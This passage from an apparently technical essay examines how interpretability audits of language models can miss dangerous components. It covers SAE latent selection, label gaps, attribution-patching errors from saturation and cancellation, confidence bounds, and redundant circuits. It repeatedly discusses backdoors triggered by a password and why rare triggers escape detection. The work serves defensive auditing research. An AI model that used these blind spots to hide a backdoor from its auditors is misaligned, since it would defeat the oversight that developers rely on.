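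Similar choices can affect which latents an SAE uses in the first place. The BatchTopK design keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues argue in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) that this allows rare, strong latents to crowd out weaker but more consistent ones. Their alternative scores each latent across the whole batch and selects activations only from the highest-scoring latents.

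One of Oozeer and colleagues' scores is the square root of the sum of a latent's squared activations. In a batch of 4,000 tokens, a latent that activates 400 times with strength 1 scores √400 = 20. A latent that activates only once needs a strength above 20 to score higher. Strong latents can still score higher than common ones if they are only moderately rare. Oozeer and colleagues write that strength 10 on half the tokens would score higher than strength 100 on 5% of them, but their formula makes the second score about three times as high.

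On a small Pythia model, some versions of this method made chosen concepts easier to predict from a few latents and reduced absorption, though reconstruction got modestly worse. That tradeoff is good for describing common behaviour but less attractive for an auditor, because the method is designed to filter out rare spikes. Oozeer and colleagues also planned to measure how many rare and common features it recovers from artificial data, but their SAEs trained poorly on those data, so the loss in recall is unknown.

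### What clusters and examples leave out

Clustering shortens a list by grouping similar entries. If an auditor sorts 12 million latents into 10,000 equal clusters, each contains 1,200. Reading five entries at random from a cluster gives a 0.4% chance of seeing any particular member, and a summary of the cluster will mostly describe the majority.

An unusual latent may not get its own cluster either. K-means, a common clustering method, minimises the total squared distance between entries and the centres of their clusters. If each latent's direction has length 1, giving an isolated latent its own cluster can reduce this total by at most 4, because two such directions are never more than 2 apart. Splitting a group of 1,200 common latents might reduce each one's squared distance by 0.1, for a total of 120, so k-means would split that group instead. Some other clustering methods leave isolated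 entries ungrouped, which helps only if the auditor reads those entries.

To interpret an entry, researchers usually look at the texts that activate it most strongly. Suppose a latent activates 10,000 times in a sample, ten times on a dangerous subject and otherwise on something ordinary. If the subject does not affect how strongly the latent activates, there is a 98% chance that the 20 strongest examples will all be ordinary. If the dangerous subject activates the latent more weakly, they will all be ordinary. Adding examples from the middle and bottom of the range helps researchers find weaker activations, but ten cases in 10,000 are still easy to miss. If a latent never activates in the sample, researchers have no examples to look at.

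Automatic labels have the same gaps because a language model usually writes them from such examples. The automatic description of the "John" neuron does not mention John, because it describes when the neuron activates and not what it adds. A label can also score well on a test and still be incomplete. Suppose half the passages in a test activate a neuron, and 1% of those involve a second use that the label omits. Even if the label leads to the wrong prediction on all of them, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

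A label can also sound convincing when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate from a limited sample of inputs and testing it against specific alternatives.

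### A language model that reads every label

A language model can read every label, so nobody needs to rely on a sample. At 25 tokens per label, 12 million labels come to 300 million tokens. Reading them all removes the 98% chance that a sample would miss a single target, and it makes ranking and clustering less necessary.

An auditor reading a complete list can find only the latents whose labels reveal their relevance. If 80% of the relevant latents have such labels, and the auditor recognises 95% of those, recall is 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. Even a perfect auditor would reach only 80%. Researchers can estimate label accuracy for latents with plenty of examples, but it is likely to be lower for rarely active latents, which are also the ones an auditor is most likely to have missed already.

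The reader will also flag harmless latents. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 12,000 will need further checks. Automated experiments can handle that many, and flagging more latents is often worthwhile if it reduces misses. But the experiments only test flagged latents, so they will miss a dangerous one if nothing in its label led the reader to flag it.

Better labels therefore need evidence from outside a fixed collection of texts. The agents in Tigges and colleagues' study wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This kind of search could find uses of a neuron that don't appear in the corpus, but it would probably miss a password that works only when complete.

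Researchers can also read what a neuron adds, as Shone and Dunlap did, without first finding an input that activates it. This would help if the neuron directly promotes a revealing word, but less if it adds a signal that only later parts of the model turn into a harmful answer.

Another option is to read only the parts that have changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in its base version, and the changed neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The comparison requires a base version without the behaviour, so it could not isolate a behaviour the model learned in pre-training.

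## Why do gradient estimates overlook components that matter?

Ranking components by how active they are can miss important ones, so researchers often rank them by their effect on the output. Measuring every effect directly with activation patching is too slow for a large model. At 1,000 runs per second, patching Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron positions one at a time would take a month for one pair of prompts and more than eight years for 100 pairs. Attribution patching is far faster, but it sometimes gives an important component a score close to zero.

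### The attribution-patching formula

Let a be a component's activation on a prompt that shows the behaviour, and a′ its activation on a comparison prompt. If L is the chosen measure of the output, attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a with a′ as

(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

The gradient ∂L/∂a is the rate at which L changes when the activation a changes by a tiny amount. If a goes from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.1, the estimated change in L is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

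A forward pass, an ordinary run of the model, gives every component's activation on one prompt. A backward pass works from the output towards the input and gives all the gradients. Each pair of prompts therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. With several pairs, Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates so that estimates of opposite sign don't cancel.

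The estimate would be exact if L changed linearly between a and a′. Where L curves, the estimate can be too high or too low. A search misses components when their estimates are far too low, and Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of such underestimates, saturation and cancellation.

### Saturated attention

An attention head computes a vector called a query at the current position and a vector called a key at each earlier position. The dot product of the query and a key is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is

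w = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

where s is that position's score relative to the others. This is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends.

Suppose the score s is 6, and patching the key lowers it to −2. The weight w falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The gradient at s = 6 is w(1 − w), or about 0.0025. Multiplying this by the change in score, −8, predicts a change of −0.02, which is more than 40 times too small.

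Exchanging the two prompts would help in this example. The gradient at −2 is 0.105, which predicts a rise of 0.84, close to the true 0.88. But if the score rises from −6 to 2, the true change is again 0.88 but the prediction is back to 0.02, so neither choice of starting prompt is safe in general.

Kramár and colleagues patched activations between a prompt about Barcelona and one about Beijing in the open model Pythia-12B. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys that changed the attention weights a lot. This could matter for backdoors. A head that reliably detects a password might give it nearly all its attention, so its gradient could be tiny on the prompts that trigger the backdoor.

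### Effects that nearly cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the model's running vector, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. When these two effects nearly cancel, a modest error in estimating one can make the estimated total far too small. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient gives the direct effect correctly but overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

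Kramár and colleagues checked for this by dividing the direct effect by the total effect for three neurons that attribution patching had badly underestimated. The ratio was 12.2 for one and 5.35 for another, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that have a direct effect. With a ratio of 12.2, an error of less than 10% in estimating the indirect effect can bring the total estimate to zero. The third neuron had no direct effect, so the ratio could not explain its low estimate.

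If the two parts cancelled exactly, patching the component would not change the output, so exact patching would miss it too. Redundant components cause a similar problem, which better gradient estimates cannot solve.

### Two repairs

Kramár and colleagues address saturation by recomputing the softmax. This gives the exact change in the attention weights, −0.88 in the earlier example, which they multiply by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. If that gradient is 0.5, the estimate becomes −0.44 instead of −0.01. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes. The estimate still treats everything after the softmax as linear.

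For cancellation, they use a method called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer. If e₁ to e_L are a component's estimates from these passes, its new score is

(|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |e_L|)/(L − 1)

Suppose the component with the direct effect of 1 is in a 12-layer model, and its indirect effect passes entirely through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01 as before. The new score is 1.1/11 = 0.1. It matches the true effect only by coincidence, but it is ten times the original estimate, so researchers are more likely to patch the component and discover its effect.

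Kramár and colleagues call the method with both repairs AtP* and recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts. Near-cancellation tends to depend on the pair, so averaging over many pairs already reduces it and GradDrop adds less. For large sets of prompts, they suggest repairing only the softmax when studying attention, and using plain attribution patching for neurons.

### The cost of finding every important component

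Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They had also patched each component separately, so they knew the true ranking. They counted the forward passes needed to estimate all effects and then patch components in order of estimated effect until the K most important had been found. A perfect ranking would need only K patches.

Attribution patching took less compute than every alternative tested, including patching random subsets and patching large blocks of components before searching inside the blocks with the largest effects. AtP* found some components that plain attribution patching had ranked too low. Both methods did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated passages of ordinary text, so they do not seem to depend on carefully matched prompts.

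The amount of computation needed depends heavily on whether the target is 90% or 100% recall. Suppose 100 neurons matter, and a method ranks 99 of them in its top 150 and the last one 20,000th. Reaching 90% recall takes at most 150 patches, but reaching 100% takes 20,000. In the Pythia-12B tests, lowering the target to 90% removed most of the extra computation caused by misses, which shows that AtP* ranked only a small minority of important components badly.

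An auditor looking for a single dangerous component has good reason to care about the last 10%, but can't tell when the search has reached 100% without a true ranking. Kramár and colleagues designed their confidence bound for this situation.

Their tests covered only a few sets of prompts and one family of models. AtP* also did notably worse on one task when they patched in the opposite direction, copying activations from the normal prompt into the run on the comparison prompt, and they could not explain why.

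### Larger components and other gradient methods

Attribution patching works best on small components such as single neurons and heads. Patching a whole layer's output usually changes more of the computation, so a straight line is a worse approximation. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing the estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts in each of eight models. The prompts were sentences in which the model has to choose the right name, as in the earlier example about Mary and John.

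RelP keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that it uses a replacement model with the same forward pass but different rules for the backward pass. For example, GELU, a common activation function, multiplies a neuron's input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, and RelP treats this factor as a constant in the backward pass.

At x = −0.75, GELU is almost flat, with a gradient of about 0.0008. If patching raises x to 2, the neuron's activation rises by 2.1, but the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.002. RelP uses Φ(−0.75), which is 0.23, instead of the gradient, and predicts a rise of 0.62. That is less than a third of the true change, but it is much less likely than 0.002 to leave the neuron at the bottom of a ranking.

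The table shows how closely each method's estimates correlated with exact patching, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

| Model | Layer outputs patched | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Attention | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 small | MLP | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | Attention | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 large | MLP | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | Attention | 0.40 | 0.57 |
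| Qwen2-7B | MLP | 0.47 | 0.62 |

RelP needs no more compute than attribution patching and is clearly better for MLP outputs. But for Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, neither method's estimates correlated strongly with exact patching. Jafari and colleagues did not use a special rule for attention, and they suggest that choosing the rules more carefully could help. Even a method with a high correlation can miss some components, because a few very large effects can dominate the correlation while the estimates for several moderately important components are close to zero.

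*When Attribution Patching Lies* measures misses more directly, by checking how many of the attention heads with the largest true effects also have the largest estimated effects. The share depends strongly on the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching found 86% of the ten most important heads when the model had to choose a name, but only 40% when it had to complete a factual statement. The share was 93% for names in GPT-2 small and only 30% for facts in Pythia-410M.

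A search with high recall can still miss an important component. For the name task in GPT-2 small, the top 20 estimates included 19 of the 20 most important heads. The missing head had the seventh-largest true effect, and researchers already knew of its role in detecting repeated words. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th.

The paper traces most of the error to the network after the patched component. Correcting only for the curve of a neuron's own activation function produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction. Its authors instead add a second-order term, which uses the curvature of the final output measure:

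½(a′ − a)² · ∂²L/∂a²

This version is for a single number, but the same idea works for vectors. The curvature also gives a score for spotting unreliable estimates before patching the components.

For the attention score that falls from 6 to −2, adding the second-order term changes the prediction from −0.02 to −0.10, still far from the true −0.88. The curve is so flat at 6 that even its curvature there is a poor guide to its shape near zero. Splitting the change into five equal steps and recomputing the gradient and curvature at each gives −0.92.

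In the GPT-2 name task, the five-step method reduced the error on the five most important heads from 18% to 3% of the range of true effects. For factual statements in Llama, it reduced the error only from 53% to 49%, so the correction helped least where attribution patching had the largest errors. Another method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. It was about as accurate in smaller models, but applying it separately to every head of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 days of GPU time per task.

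### Correcting estimates with exact measurements

If the errors follow a pattern, researchers can measure a few components exactly and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) proposes such a method, called Guided-AP. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so one correction can improve many estimates.

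Guided-AP was tested on three layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. On each prompt, the method patches 256 neurons per layer. It chooses 64 of them at random, in equal numbers from eight groups that range from the smallest estimates to the largest. The other 192 are the neurons with the largest estimates. The method adds the median error found in the random sample to the estimate for every neuron it does not patch.

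The comparison method used the same amount of time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower for names, 20% lower for matching verbs to their subjects and 26% lower for facts. Both methods had nearly perfect recall of the ten largest effects, so there was almost no room for improvement on that measure.

Zhang and colleagues also corrected effects averaged over many prompts. They used 1,600 exact measurements from 50 prompts to learn how far off attribution patching tends to be for each attention head, then applied these corrections to 100 new prompts. For factual statements, the error of the averages fell by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B relative to uncorrected attribution patching, an easier comparison than the one for single prompts. For names in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised the error by 52%, probably because the measured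 prompts were unrepresentative for some heads. Recall of the ten largest average effects did not clearly improve in either model on any task.

### Why lower error may not mean fewer misses

An average error weights every component equally, and most components in a large model have very small effects. Suppose attribution patching underestimates 14,335 neurons by 0.001 each and estimates zero for the last neuron, whose true effect is 0.5. The errors add up to about 14.8. Adding 0.001 to every estimate reduces the total to about 0.5, which cuts the average error by 97%. But the important neuron's estimate is now only 0.001, so researchers looking for large effects would still ignore it.

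Guided-AP's random sample is large enough to estimate a typical error, but with 64 measurements out of a possible 14,336, it has only a 0.4% chance of including this unusual neuron.

The corrections for averages can miss important heads for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues measured only the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, which for factual statements covered 13% of the heads in Qwen3-8B and 18% in Qwen2.5-7B. All other heads kept their original estimates. If attribution patching gives an important head a very small estimate on every prompt, the method will never measure that head, and the error will go undetected.

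Recall can fall even when the average error shrinks. In one test on Qwen3-8B, a variant that used curvature estimates to choose which heads to patch reduced the average error by 11% but lowered recall of the ten largest effects from 99.2% to 97.0%.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* shows a similar pattern for GIM, a method that changes how gradients pass through the softmax. On 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, the error across attention heads was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP* and 2.6% for GIM. But in a larger test on factual statements, GIM found 29% of that model's five most important heads, compared with 31% for attribution patching. In Llama-3.1-8B, GIM found 24% and attribution patching found 46%. GIM did worse than attribution patching in 17 of 18 comparisons, which covered the top five and top ten heads for nine combinations of model and task. These results are a good reason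 not to use GIM to rank heads in an audit, but they don't show that it fails at its intended task of scoring the connections in a circuit.

An auditor would learn more from the true effects of the components that a method ranks low. Kramár and colleagues' cost of 100% verified recall reflects those effects, because one badly ranked component can raise it sharply. Recall of the top ten is more useful than average error, but it leaves out all the components below them, and an auditor may care about some much further down the list.

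Researchers can now avoid gradient estimates if the search is narrow enough. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, exactly patching all 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B took between 53 and 125 seconds per prompt on one GPU. At that rate, all 42 layers would take roughly 40 to 90 minutes per prompt. An auditor with a few suspicious prompts could do this, but testing thousands of prompts, or treating every token position as a separate component, would still require an approximation.

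## Can the size of an overlooked component be bounded?

Researchers who can't patch every component can still try to show that none of the ones they skipped has a large effect. Kramár and colleagues propose testing this by patching the skipped components in random groups instead of one at a time.

### Patching random subsets

The test starts with components ranked by AtP*, the version of attribution patching with repairs for saturation and cancellation. Researchers set aside the top components (1,024 in the paper's examples), which they can patch individually. They then draw a random subset of the rest, including each component with a small probability p, patch the whole subset at once and record how much the output changes. They repeat this many times, drawing a new subset each time and, if they are studying many pairs of prompts, a new pair as well.

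Every run provides evidence about every remaining component. For a given component, let A be the average change in the runs that patched it and B the average change in the runs that did not. If effects add up, the other components contribute about equally to A and B, so A − B estimates the given component's effect.

Suppose p is 0.03 and researchers do 10,000 runs, so each component is in about 300 subsets. If A is 0.52 and B is 0.50, the estimated effect is 0.02. If the results of single runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error s of this estimate is about 0.1/√300, or 0.006. The same 10,000 runs would give an estimate for each of a million components, while patching each one separately would take a million runs for every pair of prompts.

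Most statistical tests start from the hypothesis that there is no effect and look for evidence against it. Here researchers want to reject the hypothesis that the effect is large, meaning at least some threshold θ in either direction. They calculate

t = (θ − |A − B|)/s

The p-value is the chance of a t at least this high if the true effect were exactly θ. For θ = 0.04, t is 3.3 and the p-value is about 0.0004, so an effect of 0.04 is implausible. For θ = 0.03, t is 1.7 and the p-value is about 0.05, which is too high to rule out an effect of 0.03 with 99% confidence.

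### One p-value for a million components

To conclude that no remaining component has an effect of θ or more, the researchers have to reject an effect that large for every component. They can do this only if the largest p-value is below the significance threshold.

Researchers can rule out effects of at least θ in a million components without the usual correction for multiple tests, which is a stricter threshold in each test. If one component does have an effect that large, they will wrongly conclude that none does only if the test for that component goes wrong, which happens at most 1% of the time at 99% confidence. The other 999,999 tests cannot raise this figure. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) gives the same reason for leaving out the correction, which is that there is only one opportunity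 to reject the combined hypothesis wrongly. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does correct for the number of components because it gives each one its own verdict, and a million verdicts with an error rate of 1% each could include 10,000 errors.

Researchers also have to choose the set of components before the runs. The earlier bound on inactive latents needed a correction for the size of the dictionary because the data determined which latents it covered. The same problem would arise here if researchers looked at the results, patched the components with large p-values individually, and applied the test to the rest. If 1,000 components had effects just above θ, about ten would pass by luck, and only those ten would remain in the set. Testing the smaller set on new runs would solve this.

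To turn the test into a bound, researchers look for the lowest θ that they can still reject for every component. With hundreds of runs per component, the lowest θ that one component allows at 99% confidence is approximately

|A − B| + 2.33s

The bound for the whole set is the largest of these values. For the component above, the formula gives 0.034. It gives 0.028 at 90% confidence, where the multiplier is 1.28, and 0.039 at 99.9% confidence, where the multiplier is 3.09.

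The number of components still matters, because each one adds a chance of a misleadingly high estimate. If a million components had no effect at all, the largest |A − B| would typically be about 4.9s by chance. The bound would then be about 7.2s, or 0.04, and halving it would take four times as many runs. The test can also be stricter than necessary. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), a paper on experiments with several outcomes, notes that when two independent hypotheses are both true, the chance of wrongly rejecting both is only the square of the error rate, or 0.01% for a 1% test.

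Kramár and colleagues show how the bound changes with the number of runs in two cases, and compare it with separately measured true effects. In the first case, a single pair of prompts, AtP* had missed a fairly important component, and the bound fell to that component's true effect reasonably early. In the second, a distribution of prompts, AtP* had missed no component with a large effect, and the bound kept falling as they added runs. The test also took much less compute relative to the rest of the search in the second case. With 100 pairs of prompts, patching the top 1,024 components on every pair takes 102,400 runs, while the test needs only one run for each random subset.

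### What the bound assumes

The calculation relies on the assumption that the effect of patching a subset of components is close to the sum of their separate effects. Kramár and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased if components do not interact. If components interact in pairs, the bias in a component's estimate is p times the sum of its interactions with all the others.

Suppose a component has an effect of 0.1 on its own, but each of 1,000 other components reduces this by 0.002 when researchers patch them together. If each component is included in a subset with probability p = 0.03, a subset contains about 30 of the 1,000, so the estimate will average 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but its average would still be 0.04. Lowering p to 0.01 would raise the average to 0.08, but each component would then be in a third as many runs. Kramár and colleagues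 used 0.01 or 0.03 when they tested random subsets as a search method, because larger values did consistently worse. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) similarly assumes that effects roughly add up, since it removes random subsets and fits a linear model to the results.

Redundancy violates this assumption, and setting components aside can hide the redundancy. The backup heads in GPT-2 small matter mainly when the three main heads are gone. If the main heads are among the top-ranked components, the random subsets never include them, and the backups will seem unimportant in nearly every run.

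The t-test also assumes that the results are roughly normal and not skewed, which Kramár and colleagues found tended to be true of their data. Additivity would predict this for a single pair of prompts, because each run would then add up many small effects. The researchers suggest that a bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs instead of assuming a normal distribution, may be more reliable but would take more compute. A bootstrap still cannot account for a large effect that appeared in none of the runs.

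The bound applies only to the chosen components, prompts and measure of the output. For example, suppose a feature is spread over 1,000 neurons, each with an effect of 0.001. Each neuron would fall below a threshold of 0.04, but patching all of them together would change the output by about 1.

### An average over prompts can hide a rare component

Even if all these assumptions hold, the bound limits only a component's average effect. Suppose a component changes the output by 5 units on one prompt in 10,000 and does nothing on the rest. Its average effect is 5/10,000 = 0.0005, well below a bound of 0.04. That bound would even permit a change of 5 units on one prompt in 125.

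There is a 97% chance that none of the 10,000 runs in the example would show this effect. A run shows it only if it uses the right prompt and also patches the component, which has a probability of 0.0001 × 0.03, or three in a million. If one run did show it, A would rise by only 5/300, or about 0.017, and the bound might not change.

Lowering the bound to 0.0005 with the same noise would take about 70 million runs, which is impractical. Many ordinary components probably have steady effects of that size, so the bound might never get that low, and the rare component would not stand out among them.

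*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains a theorem by Bahadur and Savage, which shows that no method can give a finite confidence interval for the mean of an unbounded quantity without some assumption about its distribution. An event with probability τ and size v/τ adds v to the mean however small τ is, and *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) points out that sampling can't rule out such an event. Kramár and colleagues measure changes in a log probability, which has no fixed limit, so their bound is finite only because they assume approximate normality.

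In practice, the bound on the average may well be right. To raise the average by 0.04, a component that acts on one prompt in a million would have to change the log probability by 40,000, which is hardly realistic. But an auditor looking for a backdoor cares about a component's effect on the prompts where it acts, and the average can hide that effect. A component that changes the log probability by 5 on one prompt in 10,000 changes the average by only 0.0005.

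The test also uses the signed average, so effects of opposite sign can cancel across prompts. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio. They divide the absolute value of the summed effects by the sum of their absolute values, then subtract the result from 1. The ratio is 1 when the effects cancel completely and 0 when they all have the same sign. They report that cancellation is common in their name task.

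An auditor could avoid averaging by testing each pair of prompts separately. If 10,000 randomly chosen pairs all passed at threshold θ, the auditor could conclude from the zero-event bound, with 95% confidence, that at most about three pairs in 10,000 involve an overlooked component with an effect of θ or more. This would be much more useful for safety, but at 10,000 runs per pair it would take 100 million runs, and it still would not rule out the component that acts on one prompt in 10,000.

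An auditor who already suspects what triggers the behaviour can check for the component with less work by testing only prompts that contain the trigger. On those prompts, the same component has an average effect of 5, so even a loose bound would be enough to detect it or rule it out.

### Bounding the error of one estimate

*When Attribution Patching Lies* offers a bound for one component on one pair of prompts, so nothing is lost by averaging. Let δ = a′ − a be the change in the component's activation. The exact effect of patching it is

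L(a + δ) − L(a) = L′(a)δ + ½L″(a)δ² + r

The first term is the attribution-patching estimate. The second is the correction for curvature described earlier, and r is whatever remains. Suppose that when the activation moves a distance x from a towards a′, the curvature L″ changes by at most Cx. Taylor's theorem then gives

|r| ≤ C|δ|³ ∫₀¹ t(1 − t) dt = C|δ|³/6

The true effect of a component that nobody has patched is therefore at most

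|L′(a)δ| + ½|L″(a)|δ² + C|δ|³/6

If the three terms were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the effect could not exceed 0.06.

The formula uses the curvature of the final output because most of the error arises in the network after the component. In the paper, this curvature was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). A bound that used only the activation function's curvature would therefore be of little use.

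A valid bound can also be too loose to help, because it grows with the cube of the change. For the S-shaped curve of an attention weight, C is never more than 1/8. If the attention score changes by 0.5, the bound on the remainder is 0.0026, which is small enough to be useful. If the score falls from 6 to −2, the bound is 10.7, although an attention weight can't change by more than 1. Splitting the change into K equal steps, as in the five-step method, divides the bound by K², so 20 steps would reduce it to 0.027.

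Nobody has a simple value of C, like 1/8, for a whole language model. The paper estimates C by calculating the curvature at the start, middle and end of the change. This can miss a sharp bend between those points, so it gives a lower limit on C, but a guarantee needs an upper limit.

The researchers compared the resulting bound with the actual error left after the second-order correction. The bound held for 82% of about 2,900 combinations of head and prompt in GPT-2 small, and for 95% of about 4,200 in Gemma-2-2B. The bound was typically 3.4 times the actual error in GPT-2 and 7.6 times in Gemma. The failures in GPT-2 were mostly in the first layer, where the curvature changes fastest. A bound that fails 18% of the time is useful for deciding what to check, but it can't support a claim that the search missed no important head.

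### The reliability score

The paper also turns the curvature into a warning. Its reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first:

R = |½L″(a)δ²| / |L′(a)δ|

A high R is a sign that the first-order estimate is unreliable. In the attention example where the score falls from 6 to −2, the first-order estimate is −0.02 and the second-order term is −0.08, so R is about 4. The estimate is indeed unreliable, but R understates the true error, which is about 44 times the estimate.

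With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting only those components reduced the median error by 10%, 24% and 30% respectively. The score also flagged the GPT-2 head that attribution patching had wrongly ranked 27th, giving it a value of 1.32. The correction moved that head to 12th, still below its true rank of 7th.

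In a separate test on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the same threshold caught 89% of the bad estimates, meaning those with an error above 50%. But it flagged 40% of all the estimates, and only 36% of those flagged were bad. These figures imply that about 580 estimates were bad and that the score missed about 60 of them. The score did much better on components with larger effects. In each of the top three quartiles by true effect, it ranked a bad estimate above a good one more than 97% of the time in every model tested. This is encouraging because a serious miss has a large true effect by definition.

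Once the score has flagged a component, patching it may be better than correcting its estimate. Zhang and colleagues found that one curvature calculation took about as long as 15 exact patches. On the name task in Gemma-2-9B, applying the second-order correction to 256 neurons took 19 seconds per layer and reduced the relative error from 1.47% to 1.32%. Patching the neurons with the largest estimates instead took under 3 seconds and reduced the error to 1.29%. The correction makes more sense when exact patches are slow or the number of flagged components is very large.

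### Estimates at or near zero

The score R is hardest to interpret for the components most likely to be missed, whose first-order estimates are close to zero. Dividing by a tiny estimate can give a high R even if the possible error is negligible. For example, if the first term is 0.000001 and the second is 0.00001, R is 10, but both terms are negligible. If the estimate is exactly zero, R is undefined. The paper recommends looking at the absolute size of the error in such cases, and its procedure automatically flags every component with an estimate of zero.

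When the first-order estimate misses an effect, the second-order term sometimes accounts for it. For example, if L = a² and patching raises a from 0 to 3, the first-order estimate is zero because the slope at 0 is zero, but the second-order term is 9, which is exactly the change in L.

Saturation is a harder case. Suppose an attention score starts at 20 and patching lowers it to −2. The attention weight falls by 0.88, but the first-order estimate is about −0.00000005 and the second-order term about −0.0000005. R is 11, which is high enough to flag the component, but the corrected estimate is still practically zero. A researcher who ranked components by corrected estimates would still miss this one, but would find it by patching every component with a high R.

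Both terms can also be exactly zero. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for any negative input and passes positive inputs through unchanged. If patching an earlier component raises the neuron's input from −1 to 2, its output rises from 0 to 2, but its slope and curvature at −1 are both zero. If the component affects the model only through this neuron, nothing measured at the starting point can reveal its effect. The cubic bound does not apply, because it assumes a smooth function and ReLU has a corner at zero. GELU is smooth, so the bound applies, but its slope and curvature are also almost zero for very negative inputs.

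### Certificates and diagnostics

A certificate guarantees a result whenever its assumptions hold, while a diagnostic only indicates where an error is likely. The inequality for the remainder r is a theorem, so a proven upper limit on C would give a certificate for that component and pair of prompts. With only an estimate of C, the inequality is a diagnostic, as is the reliability score.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* also proves that when only flagged components are corrected, the error in the sum of all the effects is at most the threshold times the total size of the unflagged estimates, plus all the cubic remainders. This guarantee also requires valid values of C. By the same reasoning, an unflagged component with a tiny estimate can have a large effect only if its remainder is large.

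Kramár and colleagues call their confidence bound a diagnostic, which seems right. It would be a statistical certificate if effects were additive and the results were normally distributed, but additivity is an approximation, and they checked normality only by inspection.

*Certified Circuits* provides a certificate guaranteeing, with a chosen confidence, that a component's inclusion in or exclusion from a circuit would stay the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset. The certificate does not bound the size of an overlooked component. If a search method leaves out an important component on almost every version of the dataset, the certificate can confirm that the exclusion is stable.

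## Can a circuit search be complete, and what would it cost to compute?

The bounds in the last section mostly assume that the effects of components roughly add up. Redundant components violate this assumption, and a search that tests one component at a time can miss them however precisely it measures their effects.

### Sufficient circuits and complete circuits

Suppose a model answers "Paris" if either of two attention heads, A and B, supplies the word. With both heads, its preference for "Paris" is 1. Removing both lowers the preference to 0, but removing either one alone leaves it at 1 because the other still supplies the word. A search that removes one head at a time therefore gives both heads a score of zero.

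A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if it can produce the behaviour with the rest of the model removed. Head A and head B are each a sufficient circuit here. A complete circuit contains every component able to contribute, so it includes both heads. A developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability by deleting a sufficient but incomplete circuit can leave the ability intact.

Many searches start from the whole model and delete components one at a time, restoring any whose deletion breaks the behaviour. In this example, a search that tests A first deletes it, because B can still supply the word, and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Either way, the resulting circuit is sufficient but contains only half of the relevant heads.

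Patching in the opposite direction can reveal simple redundancy. Researchers start from a run in which the model does not answer "Paris" and copy in one head's activation from a run in which it does. Copying in either A or B alone produces "Paris", so both heads now score 1. If the answer needs both A and B, this test misses them because copying in one alone does nothing. The removal test finds them, since removing either one destroys the answer. Running both tests on 10,000 components takes only 20,000 runs per prompt.

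But both tests can miss the same heads. Suppose the answer needs either heads A and B or heads C and D. Removing any one head changes nothing because the other pair still works. Copying in any one head also changes nothing because neither pair is then complete, so all four heads score zero on both tests. Both tests also miss a backup head that stays inactive until another head fails, since the normal run contains no useful activation to copy.

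The general remedy is to test combinations, but their number grows quickly with size. Among 10,000 components there are about 50 million pairs and 170 billion triples. At 1,000 runs per second on a single prompt, testing every pair takes 14 hours, every triple more than five years, and every group of four about 13,000 years.

### How researchers found the backup heads

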